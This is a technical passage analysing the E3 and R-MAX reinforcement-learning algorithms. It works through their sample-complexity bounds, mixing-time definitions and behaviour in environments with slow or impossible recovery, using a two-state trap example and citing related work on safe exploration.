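(R_max/ε) · N · log(N/δ) · m_known

runs are enough, with high probability, to make every state known. The agent may earn nothing during these runs. To keep this loss from lowering the overall average by more than about ε, it needs about R_max/ε exploitation runs for each exploration run. Every run lasts up to T steps, so the total number of steps is

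O(N·T·(R_max/ε)² · log(N/δ) · m_known)

After substitution for m_known, and leaving out logarithms and the payoff variance, this grows as

N⁵·T⁵·R_max⁶ / ε⁶

The failure probability δ covers three types of failure, with δ/3 for each: misleading estimates in a known state, too many failed explorations, and exploitation runs whose returns fall below their expected value.

The table gives each quantity for N = 2, T = 1,000, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, with constants and logarithms dropped. This T is the ε-return mixing time of "stay" for p = 0.01.

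| Quantity | Order | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each estimate | (ε/(N·T·R_max))² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trials of each action | (N·T·R_max/ε)⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Exploration runs | N⁵·T⁴·R_max⁵/ε⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total steps | N⁵·T⁵·R_max⁶/ε⁶ | 3.2 × 10²² |

At a billion steps per second, 3.2 × 10²² steps would take about a million years. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, T rises to 10,000 and the bound becomes 10⁵ times larger. The environment still has two states and two actions, and the only change is that a mistake takes ten times as long to undo.

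The mixing time T grows as the tolerated error ε shrinks, so the bound grows faster than the ε⁶ in the formula suggests. For "stay", T is about 1/(pε), and the bound grows as 1/(p⁵ε¹¹). Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Auer and colleagues make the same point about other environments, where the mixing time is about the diameter divided by ε.

Kearns and Singh wrote that they had made "no serious attempt to minimize these worst-case bounds" and had aimed only to prove that polynomial bounds exist. They expected an implementation to do considerably better on natural problems. Parts of the bound are very loose for the two-state example, allowing for exploration runs that last 1,000 steps and succeed one time in twenty, when exploring from B almost always succeeds and takes about 100 steps.

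But m_known is a setting of the algorithm as well as a term in its analysis, so an agent that used the value in the table would choose "try" 1.6 × 10¹⁷ times before it treated G as known, and would spend about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ steps in B as a result. An agent that tried the action ten times and then stayed in G would spend about 1,000 steps in B. A practical version of E3 would therefore need a much smaller m_known, which the original proof does not justify.

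### Where the proof uses recovery

The Explore or Exploit Lemma compares the agent's return with U*(i, T), the best T-step return from its current state i. The lemma holds in every environment, including ones where mistakes are permanent, because this benchmark is measured from the current state. If an earlier action has left the agent in a poor state, U*(i, T) is low and easy to match.

The main theorem promises more, a return close to the single number opt, wherever the agent's experiments have taken it. The step from one to the other is short. Let π be the best policy among those whose ε/2-return mixing time is at most T. Then for every state i,

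U*(i, T) ≥ U(π, i, T) ≥ U(π) − ε/2 = opt − ε/2

The first inequality holds because U* is a maximum over all policies. The second holds because the definition of the mixing time applies "for all i", which includes every state where an exploitation run might begin. The proof uses recovery only in this second inequality, and it needs only the definition's lower bound on the return at horizon T.

The two-state example with p = 0.001 shows how much depends on this step. The best policy from either state is "stay", with these T-step returns:

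| T | From G | From B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.95 |

With T = 100, a run that starts in B and earns 0.05 satisfies the lemma, even though that is far below the return of 1 available in G before the agent chose "try". With T = 20,000, a run from B earns only 0.05 less than a run from G, because the agent has time to get back to G and earn 1 for most of the remaining steps. The theorem can then use the same benchmark for both states.

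The table also shows why the input must be the mixing time at accuracy ε/2. For ε = 0.1, an agent in B that used the ε-return mixing time of 10,000 steps would find a best return of 0.90, below the required opt − ε/2 = 0.95. Once both states were known, it would fail the test for exploitation and attempt to explore even though no unknown states remained. With T = 20,000, it would pass the test. For p = 0.01, using ε/2 instead of ε doubles T from 1,000 to 2,000, which multiplies the bound of 3.2 × 10²² steps by 32.

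E3 itself does nothing to make recovery possible. The exploration policy earns R_max for reaching any unknown state, whether or not there is a way back, and balanced wandering tries every action in turn. The agent will therefore enter B repeatedly. The proof still holds because T is long enough to cover the return trip, but no finite T would be long enough if p were 0.

Other forms of the guarantee leave out the step from U*(i, T) to opt. In *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) adapted E3 to very large environments in which experience in one state helps to predict what happens in similar ones. Their agent explores until further exploration would gain little, then halts and outputs a policy that is near-optimal over T steps. They point out that their results hold without an assumption about mixing. But a T-step guarantee from the final state leaves open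 whether a better return was available somewhere the agent can no longer reach quickly.

### The discounted case

E3 also has a version for discounted return, which does not use a mixing time. In that version, T is the discounting horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) up to a logarithmic factor and does not change with p in the two-state example.

The algorithm also differs in that it halts when it finds an exploitation policy whose discounted return from the current state i is close enough to the optimum V*(i). It then outputs i and the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true discounted return from i is within ε of V*(i). This guarantee does not cover the payoffs received before the algorithm halts, so the agent does not need a long period of exploitation to make up for what it lost while learning.

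Kearns and Singh bound the number of steps by

O((N·T·G/ε) · log(N/δ) · m_known)

where G is the largest possible T-step discounted return. A discounted return is a sum, not an average, so G can be as large as T·R_max, and this larger value also enters m_known. The bound then grows as N⁵T¹⁰R_max⁵/ε⁵. The tenth power of T looks much worse than the fifth power in the average-payoff case, but the two values of ε measure different things. An error of ε per step corresponds to an error of about T·ε in a sum over T steps. If the bound allows for this larger error, it becomes N⁵T⁵R_max⁵/ε⁵. The only remaining difference is one factor of R_max/ε, which the average-payoff version needs for its extra exploitation runs.

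The discounted bound doesn't grow as recovery slows because its benchmark, V*(i), falls when the agent reaches a worse state. Take the two-state example with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and p = one in a million. The best discounted return is 100 from G but about 0.01 from B, because discounting removes nearly all of G's value by the time the agent gets back there. The agent makes about a million visits to B for every two to G, so B becomes known long before G does. Once B is known, any policy is within ε of the optimum from B, and the algorithm halts there. This meets the guarantee even though the agent started in a state worth 100 and ended in one worth 0.01.

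Kearns and Singh acknowledge that this is a weaker sense of competing with the best policy. They describe the result as what a learner could expect if time restarted at 0 in its current state.

### Learning without knowing opt or T

The theorem so far assumes that, before exploring the environment, the agent knows the best return it could achieve and how long a good policy needs to approach that return. Kearns and Singh remove both assumptions.

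E3 uses opt only to decide whether an exploitation policy is good enough. An agent that doesn't know opt can first compute the exploration policy and the probability that this policy reaches s₀ within T steps, and explore if that probability is at least ε/(2R_max). If the probability is lower, the Explore or Exploit Lemma guarantees that the exploitation policy is near-optimal, so the agent can follow it.

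The disadvantage is that the agent visits everything it can reach in reasonable time before it starts to exploit, even if it has already found an excellent policy. Kearns and Singh suggest a more practical alternative, which is to explore with a probability that declines over time, for example 1/n after n steps, and exploit otherwise. A probability of 1/n declines too fast to give enough exploration in polynomial time, although they state that it does. The expected number of explorations in the first n steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows with the logarithm of n and is only about 14 after a million steps. The number of steps required therefore grows exponentially with the number of explorations the agent needs. A slower decline, such as 1/√n, would avoid the problem.

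When the agent is not given T, it runs the whole algorithm for T = 1, then for T = 2, T = 3 and so on. If the run for a given T takes P(T) steps, all runs up to that T take at most T·P(T) steps, which is still polynomial. Runs with T below the true mixing time may produce poor returns. Every later guess is large enough, because a policy that mixes within T steps also belongs to the class for any larger T. The good returns from these later runs eventually outweigh any poor returns from the earlier ones.

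If P(T) grows as T⁵, the runs for T = 1 through 1,000 together take about 170 times as many steps as the run for T = 1,000 alone. Later runs are longer still, so by the time the guess reaches about 1,470, the first thousand runs account for only a tenth of the total steps. Kearns and Singh note that a sensible implementation would share information about the environment between runs.

This procedure has no rule for when to stop raising the guess. Brafman and Tennenholtz, who use the same method in their own algorithm, warn that in both algorithms the guess eventually becomes exponential in the true mixing time. Planning T steps ahead takes time proportional to T, so each computation then also takes exponentially long. They do not consider this serious, because it happens only after an exponential number of steps, and the agent has done well for most of that time. Auer and colleagues regard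 it as a defect of the guarantee itself, because the assumed mixing time grows without limit and so the bounds become exponential in the true mixing time.

An oversized guess also makes the agent explore more, because the required number of trials grows as T⁴. Each doubling of the guess multiplies that number by 16. In the two-state example, an agent that already had plenty of evidence against "try" would keep returning to B to collect more, because a longer planning horizon requires more accurate estimates. Its average payoff would stay close to the benchmark only because its exploitation runs would also grow longer.

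Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that the agent could eventually recognise that its model is accurate enough, either because every state is known or because the unknown ones are too hard to reach to matter. This would work in many environments, but the agent cannot rule out a transition so rare that it has not yet occurred. If it has waited in B for a million steps without leaving, it has good evidence that p is below about one in 100,000, but none about whether the right T is a hundred million or a trillion.

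Estimating the mixing time directly requires a significant number of samples, according to *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019). The paper therefore develops algorithms that avoid estimating it, unlike earlier methods that took an upper bound on the mixing time as an input.

*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) shows why it is hard to fix a stopping point in advance. In one of its examples, the policy with the better long-run return does worse than another policy for at least the first n₀ steps, and n₀ can be made arbitrarily large without adding states. A learner that stopped too early would settle on the wrong policy, and it could not tell from N and k how many steps it needed.

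They also prove that no number of samples fixed by the number of states, the number of actions and the bias span is always enough to estimate the optimal policy's span. In their proof, a tiny change in one payoff determines whether the optimal policy has a small span or a very large one, and telling the two cases apart can take arbitrarily many samples. Their algorithm instead estimates the diameter to within a factor of four, so it can stop without prior knowledge of the environment. For learners that never have to stop, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) credits Boone and Zhang with an algorithm whose total shortfall depends on the bias span, although the learner does not know the span beforehand.

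## Kearns and Singh's extension to environments with permanent mistakes

The proof of E3's main theorem relies on a good policy coming close to its long-run return within T steps from any starting state, and at p = 0 no T is long enough. Kearns and Singh at first avoid such cases by assuming that the environment is unichain, so that every policy settles into a single recurrent class. Near the end of their 2002 paper, they extend the theorem to all finite decision processes, including those with traps. They keep the algorithm the same but change the definition of the mixing time and the return that the theorem guarantees.

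### Why a unichain process has no avoidable traps

Let C be a set of states that no action can leave. An agent that starts in C stays there, so every policy has a recurrent class inside C. Suppose that under some policy, an agent that starts outside C might never enter it. Because the process is finite, an agent that never enters C eventually settles in a recurrent class outside C. The policy then has at least two recurrent classes, so the process is not unichain.

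In a unichain process, therefore, the agent ends up in C whatever it does. For example, suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 once it breaks, and it cannot be repaired. It breaks with probability 0.001 per step if the agent runs it gently and 0.01 if the agent runs it hard. This process is unichain because the machine eventually breaks under every policy. Running it hard lowers the agent's expected total reward by about 900, but the asymptotic return is 0 either way. The broken state is not a trap in the sense used here, because no higher long-run return was available before the agent entered it.

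The two-state example with p = 0 is different because "stay" keeps the agent out of B forever. The unichain assumption excludes this example and every other process in which a wrong choice permanently lowers the average return the agent can attain.

Checking the assumption can be hard even when all the transition probabilities are known. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proved that deciding whether a process fails to be unichain is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Finding the sets of states that no action can leave is easier, since it only requires tracing which states lead to which.

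Brafman and Tennenholtz describe E3 as assuming irreducibility, meaning that under every policy, each state can be reached from every other. This is stricter than Kearns and Singh's own assumption, and it would rule out both the breaking machine and the two-state example with p above 0.

### The new definitions

The original definition compares a policy's early return with a single long-run value, which may not exist in a multichain process. The new Definition 5 uses a separate value, U(π, i), for each start state i. The ε-return mixing time of any policy π is the smallest T such that

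|U(π, i, T′) − U(π, i)| ≤ ε for every T′ ≥ T and every state i

The ε-return mixing time is finite for every policy in every finite process, even one with traps, because the average payoff from each state converges and there are only finitely many states.

The new Definition 6 scores each policy by its worst start state. If Π(T, ε) is the class of all policies whose ε-return mixing time is at most T, the benchmark is

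opt(Π(T, ε)) = max over π in Π(T, ε) of [ min over i of U(π, i) ]

In a unichain process, U(π, i) is the same for every i, and both definitions reduce to the originals. Kearns and Singh say that with these changes all their average-payoff results extend to arbitrary decision processes "without modification". They do not write out the argument, but it takes only one more inequality than before. Let π be the policy that attains opt when the mixing time is measured at accuracy ε/2. Then for every state i,

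U*(i, T) ≥ U(π, i, T) ≥ U(π, i) − ε/2 ≥ opt − ε/2

The theorem no longer assumes that the agent can recover. The middle inequality used to express that assumption, because it guaranteed nearly the same return from every state. Now it guarantees only that the agent soon earns whatever π can earn from i in the long run. The last inequality holds because opt is the policy's return from its worst state.

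Kearns and Singh also mention handling multichain processes by requiring only that the learner reach, in polynomial time, a state from which it has a near-optimal policy. This resembles their discounted guarantee, which covers multichain processes without change.

### The two-state example as p falls to 0

The table shows what the new definitions give for the two-state example with ε = 0.1. The last column is the order of E3's bound on the number of steps, N⁵T⁵R_max⁶/ε⁶, with T set to the mixing time of "stay".

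| p | Mixing time of "stay" | opt when T is at least that long | opt for T = 1,000 | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 3.2 × 10³² |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 × 10⁷ |

As p falls towards 0, the mixing time grows without limit. But at p = 0 it drops to 1, and the bound is 10²⁵ times smaller than at p = 0.0001. Judged by mixing time alone, the environment with the permanent trap would be the easiest of the four to learn.

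The mixing time measures how long a policy's return takes to get close to its own long-run value. An agent that follows "stay" from B earns almost nothing at first, whether p is 0.0001 or 0. If p = 0.0001, its long-run return is 1, and it needs about 100,000 steps to close most of the gap. If p = 0, its long-run return from B is 0, which it earns from the first step, so there is no gap. From G, it earns its long-run return of 1 on every step, so there is no gap there either.

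Impossible recovery lowers the return that E3 is guaranteed to reach, whereas slow recovery lengthens the time the learner is given to reach it. At p = 0, "stay" has a return of 1 from G and 0 from B, so its score is 0. "Try" has a return of 0 from both states, so the benchmark is 0. E3 is therefore guaranteed only a return above −0.1, which every learner achieves regardless of its actions.

Mathematicians call this kind of jump a singular perturbation. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, illustrate it with an example from Schweitzer, in which a process moves between two states with the same small probability in each direction. If that probability is positive, the process spends half its time in each state in the long run, wherever it starts. If it is 0, the process stays where it started. The matrix of long-run probabilities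 therefore has rank 1 for any positive probability, however small, and rank 2 at 0. The rank changes in the same way under "stay", which goes from one recurrent class to two at p = 0.

Avrachenkov and colleagues point out that in practice, transition probabilities are usually estimated with some error. A learner that has waited in B for a long time without leaving estimates p as 0. If the true value is one in a million, this estimate is almost exactly right, but the long-run return of "stay" from B is 0 in the estimated model and 1 in reality. E3 avoids this problem by planning over T steps. For T = 1,000, the true return is about 0.0005, which is close to the estimated model's 0.

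For the same reason, the jump disappears when T is fixed. In the column for T = 1,000, the benchmark falls from 1 to 0.001 as soon as "stay" mixes too slowly to qualify, then declines smoothly to 0. For a learner with a limited number of steps, the theorem's benchmark is nearly the same whether recovery takes too long or never happens.

### A trap that pays 0.3

Suppose the reward in B is 0.3 instead of 0. An agent in B then receives 0.7 less per step than in G, so the mixing time of "stay" is about 0.7/(pε). For the three positive values of p in the table, this is 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps. At p = 0 the mixing time again drops to 1, but the benchmark drops only to 0.3.

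The theorem now guarantees a return above 0.2. Every learner in this example still achieves that, because no reward is below 0.3. The guarantee is nontrivial when there is something to learn inside the trap. Suppose that at p = 0 "try" leads to a trap with two states, B with reward 0 and C with reward 0.3, and that the agent can stay or cross in each. The benchmark is still 0.3, and the learner has to discover that it should cross to C and stay there. E3 does this in polynomial time. The guarantee does not depend on how much reward the agent gave up by entering the trap, and would be the same if the reward in G were 0.31 instead of 1.

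Taking the minimum over all states can also make the benchmark lower than it needs to be. If we add a state D that has a reward of 0, has no exit and cannot be entered from any other state, the benchmark falls from 0.3 to 0, even though an agent that starts in G will never reach D. The inequality in the proof has to hold only for states where the agent might begin a run, so a minimum over the states reachable from the agent's starting point would be enough.

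*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) uses a benchmark with this restriction. It studies environments that may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and defines the worst-case optimal value as the average reward that remains attainable after any finite sequence of actions. It proves that, under a condition on how quickly temporary losses end, a single policy achieves at least this value in every environment of a countable class. The result is asymptotic and gives no bound on the number of steps.

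Even with this restriction, the worst reachable trap determines the benchmark for all the others. If a third action in G led to D, the benchmark would be 0 even for an agent in the trap containing B and C. The first version of E3, which takes opt as an input, could then perform badly. It exploits whenever its exploitation policy has a return of at least opt − ε/2, which here is −0.05. Once B became known, every policy would pass this test, so the agent might stay in B forever without learning enough about C.

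The version that doesn't receive opt explores first, as long as it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state. So from B it would go back to C, learn that C is better and stay there. This agent also satisfies the alternative criterion, which compares it with the best return still possible from its current state. For an agent in a mild trap, that criterion is stricter than the worst-state benchmark, but neither counts what the agent lost by entering the trap.

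### How E3 enters the trap

In the original two-state example with p = 0, E3 starts in G with no known states, so it begins with balanced wandering. It has tried neither action, so it picks one at random. If it picks "try", it moves to B. If it picks "stay", it remains in G and takes "try" next, because it has tried that action less often. The agent is therefore in the trap after at most two actions, with a total payoff of at most 2.

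G never becomes known, because the agent cannot return to it. The agent continues wandering in B until it has tried both actions there often enough for B to become the only known state. In the partial model, no action leads from B to s₀, the state that represents all unknown states, so the exploration policy cannot succeed. The exploitation policy has a return of 0, which is above opt − ε/2 = −0.05, so the agent exploits from then on and earns nothing. Its average payoff after n steps is at most 2/n, and the theorem holds.

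More generally, if one of the k actions in a state leads to a trap, balanced wandering takes that action by the k-th visit. A more cautious rule would help in this example, since an agent that never chose "try" would earn 1 forever. But the same rule would do badly in an environment where the untried action led somewhere better.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates the problem with an example from Hutter. One action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and the other to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent with no prior knowledge that picks the first action with probability q has an expected loss of q per step in the first environment and 1 − q in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no learner can come close to the best return in both.

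Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape ($E^4$)*, extend E3 to discounted problems in which actions have safety costs and the agent must keep within a budget. Their algorithm adds an escape policy, which returns the agent to the known states as quickly as possible. The agent plans this policy for the worst case among the models consistent with its data, and switches to it when wandering in an unknown state risks exceeding the budget. This limits the safety cost of an excursion, but Bossens and Bishop assume that the environment has a limited diameter, which means the agent can always get back to the known states. That assumption fails when p = 0, so their theorem does not apply.

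To avoid the trap itself, the agent needs information from a source other than its own trials. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in multichain processes, both the agent's total shortfall and the number of questions it asks can grow more slowly than the number of steps. The result requires that the agent's policy class is not too complex, in a technical sense taken from supervised learning theory. An agent in G could then learn to avoid "try" without ever choosing it.

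### When an agent can recover from "youthful mistakes"

Kearns and Singh remark that an averaging learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes". This is correct under the unichain assumption they are making at that point, because the best long-run return is then the same from every state. The trace of E3 at p = 0 shows that the remark does not hold without that assumption.

Even when every mistake is reversible, the agent must eventually make mistakes less often. In the two-state example with p = 0.001, the agent loses about 1,000 payoffs on each visit to B. If it visits B 100 times and then stays in G, it loses about 100,000 payoffs in total, and after a million steps its average is only about 0.1 below the optimum. If it instead keeps choosing "try" on one step in a hundred while in G, it spends about 100 steps in G for every 1,000 in B, and its long-run average is only 0.09. E3 avoids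 this by limiting the total number of exploration runs for a given T.

Ryabko and Hutter separate the possibility of recovery from its speed. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can return the average reward to the best attainable level. For a countable class of such environments, one policy can bring the average as close as desired to the best infinitely often, but the average may fall in between. To keep it near the optimum, they require a stronger condition, which they call "value-stability". After k arbitrary actions, an agent that then learned which environment it was in must be able to catch up with one that had acted optimally throughout, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k.

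They also prove that this limit on the loss cannot be relaxed to one proportional to k. In one environment of their counterexample, action a always gives a reward of 1 and action b always gives 0. In the others, a also gives 1, but b gives 2 once the agent has chosen b more times in a row than it has chosen a in total. This happens only after some minimum number of a's, which differs between environments. An agent that wants to find the reward of 2 wherever it exists must keep testing b, each time for more steps than it has spent on a in total. In the environment where b always gives 0, the agent has spent more than half of its steps on b by the end of each test, so its average reward keeps falling below 1/2, when always choosing a would have given 1. An agent that stops testing b misses the reward of 2 in some other environment.

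Finite decision processes do not have this problem if some policy leads from any state to any other. Ryabko and Hutter prove that all such processes are value-stable, with a recovery loss that does not grow with k. In the two-state example, the loss after a visit to B is about 1/p, no matter how long the agent has been acting. The average therefore recovers eventually, but when p is very small, recovery can take longer than the agent will run.

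The contrast with discounting is also weaker than the remark suggests. An agent that discounts by a fixed γ looks ahead over a fixed horizon, so it may never value a recovery that takes longer. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the horizon keeps lengthening over time, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states meets the paper's condition for recovery. A discounting agent with such a horizon can also recover, because the horizon eventually becomes much longer than any finite delay. If p = 0, lengthening the horizon does not help an agent in B.

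## R-MAX: Brafman and Tennenholtz's version of the parameter

E3 chooses explicitly between exploring and exploiting. In 2002, Brafman and Tennenholtz published R-MAX, which replaces this choice with a single rule. The agent always follows the policy that looks best in its model, and the model assumes that any action the agent has not tried often enough leads to the maximum payoff forever. They also changed the definition of the ε-return mixing time, partly to cover games against an opponent. Their version measures every policy by its worst start state, and they defended that choice at more length than Kearns and Singh had.

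### An optimistic model

R-MAX keeps a model with the N real states and, like E3, one extra state, s₀. At first, every action in every state of the model gives a reward of R_max and leads to s₀, where the agent receives R_max on every later step. The first time the agent tries an action in a given state, it replaces R_max in the model with the reward it observes. One observation is enough only if rewards are fixed, whereas Kearns and Singh also allow random rewards. The transition to s₀ remains until the agent has tried the action in that state K₁ times. The action then counts as known there, and the agent replaces the transition with the transition frequencies it has recorded.

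The agent computes the best T-step policy in this model from its current state. It follows the policy for T steps, or until another action becomes known, and then computes a new one.

In E3's exploitation model, s₀ has reward 0, so E3 needs a second computation to find a way to the unknown states. R-MAX gives s₀ a reward of R_max, so a single computation compares plans that lead to unknown states with plans that collect known rewards.

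Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted an algorithm that would also work in zero-sum stochastic games, where the payoff and the next state depend on the actions of two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A Markov decision process is the special case in which the opponent has only one action in each state. They doubted that E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting would carry over to the two-player case, because the opponent may steer the agent away from unknown states, so the agent cannot predict whether a plan to explore will succeed.

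### Why the agent either earns or learns

The proof rests on what they call the implicit explore or exploit lemma. For any α between 0 and 1, at least one of two things is true of a T-step run of the R-MAX policy:

- its expected return in the real environment is above the benchmark minus α;
- it plays an unknown action with probability at least α/R_max.

For a decision process, the argument takes two inequalities. Let V_model be the policy's T-step return in the optimistic model and V_real its T-step return in reality, both from the current state i. Let P be the probability that the agent plays an unknown action during the run. If the known actions are modelled exactly, then

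V_model ≥ U*(i, T)

V_model − V_real ≤ P · R_max

The first inequality holds because no action's value in the model is lower than its real value, so the best policy in the model has at least as high a return there as the best real policy has in the real environment. The second holds because a run that avoids unknown actions has the same probability and the same payoffs in the model and the real environment, and any other run differs by at most R_max per step. Together they give V_real ≥ U*(i, T) − P · R_max. If P is below α/R_max, the agent's return is within α of the best available.

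The same reasoning works against an opponent. If the opponent keeps the agent away from unknown actions, the agent stays where its model is correct and receives the return it planned for. The agent does not need to know in advance whether a run will yield payoff or information.

Brafman and Tennenholtz state the lemma in terms of their benchmark, but in the proof they compare the agent's return with U*(i, T), the best T-step return from its current state. As in E3, the lemma therefore holds even in environments with traps, but it does not account for what the agent lost by entering one.

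### The sample size

The number of trials that makes an action known is

K₁ = max( ⌈(4·N·T·R_max/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6·ln³(δ/(6Nk²))⌉ ) + 1

In the two-state example with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the mixing time of "stay" is 1,000 steps, and the first term in K₁ is 80,000³, or about 5 × 10¹⁴. The second term is about 1,900 for δ = 0.05. E3's formula for the number of trials gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ even with its constants dropped. If recovery becomes ten times slower, K₁ grows by a factor of 1,000 and E3's number of trials grows by a factor of 10,000.

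Most of the improvement comes from the sharper Simulation Lemma, which requires an accuracy proportional to 1/T instead of 1/T². The cubic bound on K₁ is still larger than necessary. The error of an average over K₁ trials shrinks roughly as 1/√K₁, but the proof allows for an error of 1/K₁^(1/3) to simplify the algebra. Applying the same Chernoff bound directly to the accuracy the proof requires, ε/(2·N·T·R_max), gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ trials for δ = 0.05. The size of K₁ matters in practice because it is a setting of the algorithm, and Brafman and Tennenholtz note that it is the only one of their bounds that someone implementing R-MAX has to consider.

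Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX attains an expected return of at least the benchmark minus 2ε, in a number of steps polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. An agent that is not given T tries successive values of it, as in E3.

### The changed definition

Let U(π, i) be the long-run average return that a policy π guarantees from state i whatever the opponent does. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of the policy as the minimum over start states:

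U(π) = min over i of U(π, i)

The ε-return mixing time of π is the smallest T such that the expected t-step return is above U(π) − ε for every t ≥ T, every start state and every way the opponent might play.

| Definition | Deviations that count | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh, unichain | above and below | the policy's single long-run return |
| Kearns and Singh, extended | above and below | the long-run return from the same start state |
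| Brafman and Tennenholtz | below only | the long-run return from the worst start state, against the worst opponent |

Because only shortfalls count, high early payoffs no longer lengthen a policy's mixing time. For example, the machine that pays 1 per step until it breaks, with probability 0.001 per step, and 0 afterwards has a long-run return of 0. With ε = 0.1, its mixing time is 1 under the one-sided definition but about 10,000 steps under the original, because the early payoffs keep the average above 0.1 until then. The proof of the guarantee still holds because it uses only the lower bound.

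But a smaller T also shortens the agent's plans. With T = 1, R-MAX considers only the next payoff, so it has no reason to run the machine gently when running it hard gives the same payoff on the next step. The theorem allows this because the benchmark is 0 either way.

For "stay" in the two-state example, the one-sided inequality doesn't change the mixing time when p is above 0. The return from B approaches 1 from below, so the mixing time is still 1,000 steps for p = 0.01. At p = 0, the policy's value is its return from B, which is 0, and its mixing time is 1. Kearns and Singh's extended definition gives the same two numbers.

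The definitions differ when slow recovery and a permanent trap occur in the same environment. Suppose p = 0.0001, and add a state D that gives a reward of 0, has no exit and cannot be entered from G or B. Under the extended definition, the mixing time of "stay" is 100,000 steps, because an agent starting in B needs that long for its average reward to approach 1. Under Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition, the policy's value is 0 because of D, and no return can be lower, so the mixing time is 1 and does not reflect the slow recovery from B. The benchmark is 0 under both definitions.

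The opponent can turn a recoverable mistake into a permanent one. Suppose that in B an opponent chooses on each step whether to hold the agent or release it, and that a released agent returns to G with probability 0.5. An opponent who always released the agent would allow a quick recovery, but one who always held it would make B a trap. "Stay" therefore guarantees a value of 0, whichever opponent the agent meets. R-MAX may earn more than the benchmark if the opponent plays badly, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

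Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, exclude opponents that can trap the learner in a bad state. They point out that a learner may enter such a state early on, before it knows the state is bad, and that if the opponent can then keep it there, its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps. They therefore assume that the learner can reach any state within D steps on average however the opponent plays, not just when the opponent cooperates. Under this assumption, their algorithm has a total shortfall of order n^(2/3) after n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

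Wei and colleagues describe R-MAX's mixing time as comparable to D/ε. In the two-state example, the longest trip takes 1/p steps on average, so D = 1/p and D/ε agrees with the 1/(pε) steps found for "stay".

A game can be hard to learn even when its policies have short mixing times. A repeated game has a single state, so a policy's expected average payoff is the same after one round as after many, and every policy has a mixing time of 1. The agent may still need many rounds to find a good policy.

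The benchmark in the R-MAX paper is ambiguous because the paper defines Opt as the best "T-step" return among policies that mix within T steps, without giving a start state. That return would be 1 if measured from G at p = 0, which R-MAX cannot guarantee. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) restates the theorem with the long-run value from the worst state. This reading agrees with Brafman and Tennenholtz's own definition of U(π) and makes the benchmark 0.

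### R-MAX in the permanent trap

At p = 0, whether R-MAX enters the trap depends on R_max, an input to the algorithm that only has to be an upper bound on the reward. Suppose the agent starts in G, where both actions give a reward of 1, and uses T = 1, the mixing time of "stay".

If the bound is exactly 1, the two actions tie. The model initially assigns each a return of 1, and the return for "stay" is still 1 after the agent takes it and receives a reward of 1, so the tie remains. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, break such ties by ordering the actions arbitrarily and taking the first. If "stay" comes first, the agent receives 1 at every step and never finds out what "try" does. If "try" comes first, the agent is in the trap after one step.

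The agent stays because it already receives 1, the known maximum payoff, so no other action can look better in its model. It has not learned that "try" is dangerous. E3 would take "try" by its second action even if it were given the same maximum.

Now suppose the bound is 2. If the agent begins with "stay", it observes a payoff of 1 and corrects the model. Over T steps, the model then gives a total of 1 + 2(T − 1) for "stay" and 2T for "try", so the agent takes "try" as its second action and enters B. Any bound above 1 has the same effect, even 1.01. (With T above 1, an agent that finished each run before planning again could stay for up to T steps first. The description in the paper has the agent plan again after every update to the model.)

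An agent that doesn't know R_max is no safer. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that it could start with an estimate and raise it whenever it sees a payoff at least as large as the estimate, though they say that this needs a more rigorous justification. In G, an agent whose estimate is 1 or less would raise it above 1 after seeing the payoff of 1, and would then take "try". Optimism about unknown actions makes R-MAX learn efficiently when it can return from its experiments, but at p = 0 that optimism leads it into B.

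Once the agent is in B, it earns nothing, and the guarantee still holds. The benchmark is 0, so the theorem's lower bound on the return is −0.2 for ε = 0.1.

The order in which an agent lists its actions matters even when recovery is possible. With p = 0.01, T = 1,000 and a bound of exactly 1, an agent that lists "stay" first never leaves G. An agent that lists "try" first keeps choosing it until it is known, because the two actions are tied until then. This takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ trials, each followed by an average wait of 100 steps in B, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps there. Both agents eventually satisfy the theorem, because the second one stays in G once it knows what "try" does.

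### The defence of the worst-state value

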